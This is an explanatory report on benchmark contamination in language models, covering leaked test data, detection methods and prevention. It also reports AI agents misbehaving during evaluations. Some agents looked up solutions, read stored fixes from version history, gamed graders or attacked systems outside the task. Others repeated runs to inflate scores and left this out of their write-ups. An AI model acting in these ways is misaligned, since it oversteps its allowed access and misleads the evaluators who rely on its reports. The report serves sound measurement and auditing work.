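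Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but the researchers thought it more likely that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They leaned this way because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

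Later work found evidence that harder mathematics tests had also leaked into training data. Some researchers had reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the training rewarded random or incorrect answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that other models, such as Meta's Llama, rarely showed these gains. It concludes that Qwen2.5 had probably been trained on widely used tests such as MATH-500, which makes the reported gains unreliable. Leaked tests can therefore make both a model and a training method look better than they are.

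### Semantic duplicates

A semantic duplicate is a training example that has the same content as a test item in different words or code, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the model Olmo 3 includes different code that does the same thing.

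Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They used software to find the closest matches for each test item and a language model to judge which were duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items in a Codeforces test. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and Olmo 3's developers have since removed those copies.

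Whether all of this counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who had practised it wouldn't be cheating. But a score on familiar problems can't show that a model can solve unfamiliar ones.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues took three benchmarks, including MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, and split each in half at random. They trained Olmo 3 further on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

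| Training material | Score before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66% | 88% | 87% | 28%, 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66% | 88% | 88% | 28%, 30% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55%, 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46% | 55% | 54% | 55%, 67% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 37% | 48% | 43% | 50%, 50% |
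| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 37% | 39% | 36% | 50%, 49% |

On MuSR, scores rose just as much on the half that had no duplicates in the new training data as on the half that did. Both halves reached about 88%, so b − a is close to zero and the mixture formula gives almost no inflation, although the whole score rose by about 22 points. An evaluator who only compared items with and without duplicates would miss the effect.

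The gains on the other half could mean that the model became better at reasoning or only that it learned the patterns of this benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call shallow generalization, because scores on benchmarks related to MuSR and ZebraLogic did not rise.

Those comparisons are weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 did little better than chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, so an improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The benchmark paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. MBPP was paired with HumanEval, another programming test, and the semantic duplicates did raise the HumanEval score, by 12 points, which looks more like a real gain in skill.

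Olmo 3 had also already trained on many of the supposedly unseen ZebraLogic and MBPP problems, or on duplicates of them. The new training examples included reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from imitating it. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates did not help, but those texts may have lacked reasoning of this quality.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic dose, which they estimated from MBPP. They added four semantic duplicates of each item in one half of MuSR to a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. The dose is less realistic for MuSR, because the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data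 got worse late in training.

### Answers found online during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when a model with web access finds the test questions and answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied it in three search agents from the company Perplexity (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions. The figure was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2–4% for GPQA. The HLE answers came from copies that users had uploaded without the original's access restrictions. In some logs, the agent replaced its own answer with a different one it had found.

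The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Across all of HLE, that is a fall of at most half a percentage point. NIST's *Background* to its own work on cheating reports the 15% as a fall in the models' performance, without saying that it applies only to the contaminated questions.

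Blocking one site does not remove every leak, because papers, blogs and copies elsewhere can contain the same questions. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than each benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Newer pages had evidently helped, although some may have contained useful information rather than leaked answers.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered sites besides Hugging Face and checked whether the retrieved pages gave the answer. It mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, where the agent found the answers to 24% of the questions. The agent got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the others. By the mixture formula, this difference added about 2.5 points to its score. Finding the question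 without the answer did not reliably help.

The largest score inflation that Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those for which its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. They detected leaked answers for only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty or leaks they missed.

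Even a high rate of exposure can have little effect on a strong system. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

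A benchmark's source material can also leak. An agent from the company Valyu found no MedQA answers, perhaps because it searched mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions are based on PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

### Cheating in agent tests

Agents that can run code have more ways to find an answer. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's summary of the work, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how evaluators set it up. The definition doesn't require the model to break an explicit rule or intend to deceive anyone.

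Solution contamination, one of two kinds of cheating that CAISI distinguishes, occurs when an agent gets information it should not have. Some agents looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges. Others, asked to fix a bug in a public program, downloaded a later version that already contained the fix. The test environment itself can also contain the answer, and CAISI once accidentally left one in a configuration file. Answers can leak in these ways even when the benchmark is newer than the model's training data.

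In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. For example, some agents were supposed to exploit a particular security flaw but instead flooded a server until it crashed.

In CAISI's logs, models cheated successfully in at least 0.1–0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks and at least 4.8% of runs on an internal set of hacking tasks. The true rates may be higher, because CAISI searched the logs with a language model that may have missed cases. Attempts to cheat were much more common. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that finds a shortcut.

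More recent models also try to cheat. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. More capable models did not consistently try more often. In one task, which the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The institute reads the transcripts behind its published results and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

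In June 2026, cheating made one important measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an independent research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

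| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

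## Can contamination be detected?

A developer can search the training data for test items, but outsiders usually have only the model and must infer from its behaviour what it was trained on. Either may show that the model could have been trained on test items, that it was, or that this raised its score. The effect on the score matters most to readers of a benchmark and is the hardest to establish.

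### Searching the training data

In the standard method, the developer splits each test item into overlapping word sequences of a fixed length, called n-grams, and searches the training data for each one. If the n-grams are 13 words long, a 40-word item gives 28 of them (words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on). The developer flags the item if any of its n-grams appear in the training data, or if more than a chosen share of them do. The share of test items flagged is the test's train-test overlap.

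Matching short runs of words produces false alarms because stock phrases are common, but long runs are easy to break. Changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words of the 40-word item breaks all 28 of its 13-word runs, although any reader would still recognise the question. Translations and paraphrases break the runs too, which is why the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed so few semantic duplicates.

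A match may also be harmless. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. They also note that bugs can make a developer's filter fail, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

Outsiders can run the same search only on the few models with public training data, and the search is expensive because the datasets can be very large. The Stack v2, a public collection of code, takes up more than 90 terabytes. For all other models, outsiders need what Zhang and colleagues call black-box methods, which use only the test and access to the model. They warn that a developer could defeat these methods by training its model not to reveal what it has memorised.

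### Unusually probable text

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the training text, so a test item with an unusually high probability may have been in the training data. Membership inference attacks use such clues to judge whether a model was trained on a given text.

The simplest score averages the log probabilities of all tokens in the text, but predictable text scores well whether or not the model has seen it. Suppose a model has trained on a ten-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 0.5, for an average of −0.69. A second ten-token sentence is new to the model but consists mostly of stock phrases. The model gives eight of its tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05, for almost the same average, −0.68.

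Min-K% scores a text using only its least probable tokens, assuming that unseen text contains a few very improbable ones and memorised text does not. With the lowest 20% of tokens, the first sentence still scores −0.69, but the second scores −3.00. Another method, Zlib, adjusts for how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorised.

Membership inference attacks are weak in practice. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) cites a large study by Duan and colleagues in which the attacks barely beat random guessing, whatever the model size or kind of text.

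*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which entrants tried to tell which files had been in the training data of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. Entrants had the unusual advantage of being able to look inside the model, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial systems. The organisers took the seen files from StarCoder2's published training data and the unseen files from a collection that excludes near-copies of that data. They then trained a simple word-counting program to separate the two groups and kept only the files it got wrong, so that entrants could not succeed just by spotting typical words or dates.

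The organisers scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen file above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The winner, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on one version of StarCoder2 and 0.753 on Mellum, a model the entrants had not worked with. SERSEM gives more weight to text that reflects a programmer's personal habits, such as comments and long variable names, and also uses the model's internal activity. The other entry and the three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

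An AUC of 0.773 is still too low for judging individual files. If SERSEM's scores for seen and unseen files follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen files will catch about 28% of seen ones. In a set of 1,000 files, 100 of them seen, it would flag 28 seen files and 45 unseen ones.

### The ordering test

Contamination is easier to detect for a whole benchmark, because weak evidence from many items can be combined. Oren and colleagues found that the order of the items can provide such evidence, with a known rate of false alarms. If the items in the benchmark's published file are in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may do so, because it may have memorised which item follows which.

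To run the test, an investigator joins all the items into one long text in the published order and records the probability that the model gives it. The investigator then shuffles the items m times and records the probability of each shuffled text. Without exposure, the published order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the m + 1 texts. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme without exposure, is

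p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p = 1/100. If four of the shuffles score higher than it, p = 5/100. With m shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of one in a million would take at least 999,999 shuffles, and the model would have to process the entire test set for each one.

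Oren and colleagues therefore devised a version that needs less computation. They split the test into blocks, for example 1,000 items into 50 blocks of 20, and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. If the model has not seen the test, these differences should average zero, and a t-test checks whether they do. This version can give very small p-values with few shuffles, because the published order only has to be more probable than the average shuffle.

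To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items:

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-value with 100 shuffles | p-value with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01, the minimum | Less than 1 in 50 billion |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01, the minimum | Practically zero |

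The method missed every test set that appeared once in the model's training data. In a further experiment, it detected some test sets that appeared twice and became fairly reliable at around four copies. Four copies were also enough to raise multiple-choice scores in experiments by Bordt and colleagues, so a leak too small for the method to detect may matter less.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With about 30 comparisons, at least one value that low would appear by chance about 3% of the time, and they treat the result as borderline.

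*MEGAVERSE* (2023) got a very different result with the same test on multilingual benchmarks. At a threshold of 0.001, the test flagged every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. Some of these findings may be false alarms. XQuAD, one of the benchmarks, asks several questions about each passage, and even a model that has never seen the file will assign a higher probability to a version that keeps those questions together than to a shuffled one.

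The test assumes that the order of the items is arbitrary, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. Numbered items and neighbouring duplicates violate it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files in MMLU, a large exam benchmark, did so and left them out. They also checked the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, whose training data could not have included the benchmarks. Developers of new benchmarks could remove the doubt by shuffling their items before publication and stating that they did.

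The test also misses contamination from paraphrases or from items that entered the training data separately, because it detects only word-for-word copies in the published order. It needs token probabilities, so evaluators cannot use it on services that return only text.

### How examples change a model's predictions

A newer method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), does not depend on the order of the items. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar kind of text better after reading an example of it. If the model has memorised the dataset, an example tells it little and can disrupt its recall. The procedure has four steps:

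1. Measure the average log probability of the tokens in one test item on its own.
2. Put another item from the same test in front of it and measure the first item again.
3. Record whether its probability rose or fell.
4. Repeat this for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose probability fell.

If the probability falls for 870 of 1,000 items, the score is 87%. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

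Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for Zlib, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for the plain average.

This is a much easier task than the one in the Poisoned Chalice competition, because each decision covers a whole dataset. The seen datasets were also large parts of the training data, such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones were newer material, such as recent benchmarks and news. The two groups therefore differed in more than exposure, and unlike the competition's organisers, the researchers did not filter out the obvious differences. A second experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers trained four models further on a chosen dataset, the score for that dataset rose above 90% every time. But training directly on a dataset exposes a model to it far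 more than an accidental leak would.

CoDeC also reacts to training on related material. After training on part of MMLU, a model had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. This helps catch paraphrases and synthetic copies, but, as Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge, a high score does not prove that the test itself was in the training data.

The CoDeC paper suggests treating scores above 80% as a warning of contamination. Most datasets that a model was not trained on score below 20%, but some reach 60%, particularly if their items have little in common. The paper therefore recommends comparing several models on the same test. Most of the more than 40 recent models it examined scored well below the warning level.

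### Completion from memory

An investigator can also prompt the model to reproduce the benchmark. One version gives the model the benchmark's name and the beginning of an item, then checks whether it continues with the original wording. This works through an ordinary chat service because it doesn't require token probabilities. A long, exact match with text that is difficult to predict is hard to explain unless the text was in the model's training data. Failure to produce a match is only weak evidence against contamination, because training on a text can improve a model's score even if the model cannot reproduce it.

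The best-known case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must repair or extend a public Python program. Each task comes from a change that the program's developers made years ago, so the original solution, called the gold patch, is on the web. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, partly because many test cases were faulty and partly because of contamination (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

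OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that this setting was probably introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the program. This detail may have come from memory, but a model can sometimes infer such details from the surrounding code. If memory explains all 31 successes, it accounts for about 6 percentage points of a score on 500 tasks.

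OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, another model judged how much new, specific information the questioned model had revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

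All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced both a description and the corrected line of code from the task's ID alone. Given a fragment of the description, GPT-5.2 supplied the exact condition the developers had added, including a password check the fragment did not mention. Claude quoted word for word a comment and several lines of code that the gold patch removed. These had been in the public program before the repair, so Claude may have memorised the program without seeing the repair or the benchmark.

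The audit proves that these models had trained on material from some of the 500 tasks, but not how many tasks were affected or how far any score was inflated. Calculating the inflation requires the share of tasks that were contaminated and the gain on those tasks, and OpenAI published neither. It reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure. Its conclusion that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure during training may be right, but the published examples can't establish it.

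In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to assess how contamination affected scores. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of that document, a Claude model compared each submitted solution with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any model, recalculated all the scores at different thresholds, and concluded that contamination did not explain the new model's improvement. This method can miss cases where a model remembers the idea behind a solution but writes it in different words.

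### The replacement, SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had recited a complete gold patch. But the questioning only tested what models had memorised in training, and the more serious leak was in the test environment.

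Each SWE-bench Pro task runs in a container, a sealed copy of the program and everything it needs. Many of these containers held the program's full change history, including the solution. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents could find the solution with ordinary version-control commands or download the repaired program from the web. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the company Poolside discovered the problem. Its model Laguna M.1 had been exploiting the change history, and gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro during one weekend of training, reaching about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks.

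Commercial models did the same. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the stored solution in more than 12% of the runs examined in a May 2026 audit by the company Datacurve, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. In June, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the solution in 63% of its successful runs. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and used an AI agent to review the logs.

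When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). If the 63% share applies to the 87.1%, the model had retrieved solutions for about 55% of all tasks. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to legitimate documentation. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a larger gap for GLM-5.2, of 21.48 points between the ordinary test and one with protection against such shortcuts.

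The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because models could copy solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. On July 8, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks rather than contamination.

### Measuring an effect on the score

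Evaluators can close a leak in the test environment and run the same model again, but they cannot remove an item from a model that has already trained on it. Instead, they compare the model's accuracy on items from before and after the end of its training data and attribute the difference to exposure. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this with GSM1k, and the Codeforces problems that revealed contamination in GPT-4 are a simpler case.

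Comparing accuracy on old and new items works with any model that can answer questions, but the new items must be as hard as the old ones and truly new. Harder items can make a clean model look contaminated, while items that closely resemble the old ones can hide contamination. Small leaks are also difficult to detect, because with 200 items in each group and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points.

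In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues audited nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. For each set-up, they checked three routes by which test material could have reached the agent: the training data, lookup during the test, and the evaluation software. They called a route closed only if they had complete evidence that it was.

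None of the 27 routes met the standard for counting as closed. A route could fail simply because records were missing, so this result shows only that exposure was possible. Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in four of the nine set-ups. All were through the evaluation software, and one was historical.

They then looked for an effect of exposure on SWE-bench Verified. They paired each of 199 tasks with a similar non-benchmark repair to the same program, and asked two models without internet access which file the developers had changed. They dropped nearly half the pairs because at least one description named the file, and one more because both members concerned the same bug. This left 100 pairs.

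GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others, a gap of 10 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +23). DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points (−7 to +21). Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either no advantage on benchmark tasks or a substantial one. If GPT-4.1's gap had stayed at 10 points, excluding zero would have required about 170 pairs.

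A second experiment, which tested whether the models could reproduce the repair itself, failed for a different reason. The automatic scorer found a match in only 3 of 168 answers, and human reviewers rejected two of those. The scorer also missed four of the five answers that the reviewers considered real reproductions. Yang and colleagues judged the scorer unreliable and drew no conclusion about how often the models reproduced a repair.

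Even a clear gap in the first experiment would have had more than one explanation. People selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which could make the right file easier for a model to find without having memorized it. The comparison repairs were also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so its training data may have included both groups, which would hide part of any real effect of memorization.

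## How are tests kept clean, and do developers report overlap?

Contamination is hard to measure after a model has trained on a test, so evaluators and developers try to prevent it. Developers can remove test items from their training data. Benchmark authors can mark their files, keep them private or write new items, and evaluators can block websites during a test.

### Filtering the training data

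Developers can measure overlap by word matching and use the same method to delete documents from their training data, but it is hard to decide which matches justify deletion. Zhang and colleagues compared a range of tests with The Pile, a public collection of training text. Some matches were leaked questions, including an arithmetic problem from MATH. Others were newspaper sentences that also appeared in a test built from comments on news sites, or stock phrases from law school admission tests. A strict filter would delete many ordinary news articles, while a loose one would leave reworded questions in place.

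The filter has to cover post-training examples as well as web text. Developers can filter only for tests they know about, so a benchmark released after training gets no protection, even if its source material has been on the web for years.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in a test's files. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop every document that contains it, which is much simpler than searching for thousands of test items. The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The code can also reveal a leak, because a model that recites it has probably trained on a document containing it.

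A canary string works only if everyone who copies the test also copies the string, and if developers choose to filter for it. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face from which other users had removed the string. The books and web pages that a test draws on never contained it. People also sometimes quote a canary string without the test, so a model can learn the string without having seen the test.

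### Private tests

If benchmark authors never publish the test items, developers are much less likely to train on them by accident. Gating is a weaker measure that makes people log in or accept conditions before they can download a test. HLE and GPQA are gated, but people with access uploaded open copies.

Some benchmarks have both public and private parts. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has public training and test sets and a semi-private set for official scores. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had stated that the model trained only on the public training set. The model had also trained on the public test set. Anthropic replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from the semi-private set, which were still usable because the model had not trained on that set.

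Private test items can still leak when evaluators send them to a company's model. A developer can also gain an advantage without seeing any items, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best score.

The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders cannot check whether the questions are clear, the answers correct and the grading fair. Outsiders were able to inspect SWE-bench Pro's containers, which is how they discovered that the containers held the solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with a private test, everyone must rely on one organisation's judgement unless it shares the test with a trustworthy third party.

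The organisation can partly remedy this by publishing a sample of the items, letting an independent auditor read the rest, and releasing old items when it retires them. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, which would later prove that the items had not changed between two models' tests but would not show whether the items were good.

### AITE: a government-run private test

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data from developers. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST runs the tests and will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

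This arrangement deals with part of the secrecy problem, because NIST is a neutral party and the data provider also knows what is in the test, but the public still cannot inspect the items. The two-page road map promises that no model will train on the data but gives no details of how NIST will test models that run only on their developers' servers.

AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. These first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and are for models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST has warned that results on so few datasets may not predict performance in other uses. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay out.

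### FrontierMath: a developer with access

A private test gives less protection if one of the developers can see it. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. The software company Vellum relays a note from Epoch AI saying that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. That access could give OpenAI's models an advantage over rivals.

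The published scores cannot show whether a developer's access to the problems raises its model's score. In Epoch AI's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A model can therefore do very well without its developer having access. OpenAI's later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports 97.6% for that model and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those percentages would fit a test of 41 problems, on which the two models would differ by only four.

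A better check would compare scores on the problems OpenAI can see with scores on those it cannot. Suppose an OpenAI model solved 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, while a rival solved 88% and 86%. The rival's 2-point gap would suggest that the first group was slightly easier, and the other 8 points of the OpenAI model's gap would suggest that access had helped. However, Tier 4 has only about 40 problems, so each group would be small enough that chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

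### Items newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised an item that did not exist when its training ended. Benchmark authors can therefore build tests from recent events, new examination papers or newly discovered software flaws. This fails if a new item is based on old material, and it works only for a limited time because later models train on later data.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack software with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built another version from 20 serious vulnerabilities from the previous three months, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

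| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

The drop is far too large to be chance, even with a margin of error of up to 21 points on 20 items. But it does not measure the effect of exposure, because the new items may be harder. OpenAI notes that some of the vulnerabilities may not allow the kind of attack the test requires, in which case no model could score 100%. To separate the two explanations, evaluators could test an older model, whose training ended before any of the vulnerabilities became public, on both versions. Any drop in its score would reflect only the difference in difficulty, provided the model could solve enough items for a drop to show.

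### Regularly renewed tests

Some benchmarks add new items on a schedule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of LiveBench, a general test of language models. Each renewal costs money, and some subjects do not produce enough new material. Renewal also makes progress harder to track, because scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

Suppose an old model scored 70% on the January edition and a new model scores 75% on the June edition. The new model appears 5 points better. If evaluators also run the old model on the June edition and it scores 62%, the new model is 13 points ahead on the same items. The old model's 8-point drop could mean that the June items are harder, or that some January items were in its training data. Evaluators can make this comparison only while the old model is still available, and they have to pay for the extra run.

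### How a clean test expires

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) shows how quickly new models can make a test unusable. Its test, InnovationEval, measures whether an AI agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. The agent must not have seen the published technique. For that technique, the study used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method from a January 2026 paper in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

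Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor) and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the improvement from each agent's method with that from SDPO.

Neither agent's method came close to SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

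Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, a selection effect that preregistration is meant to prevent. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra scored highest by building on a partial version of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its own write-up. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. The scores therefore don't show that Astra was more inventive than Sol, because the test doesn't measure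 invention when a model has memorised the answer.

Having the answer was still not enough to solve the task. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Implementing a known idea was evidently difficult in itself, so the expired test can still measure that skill.

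The test of invention was usable for about eight months, from the appearance of the SDPO paper in January 2026 until September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a knowledge cutoff of June. Rewording the task would not restore the test, because newer models have learned the technique itself. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the method, which for new models will require techniques absent from their training data. This first round tested only SDPO, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would do on other inventions.

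### Blocking sources during the test

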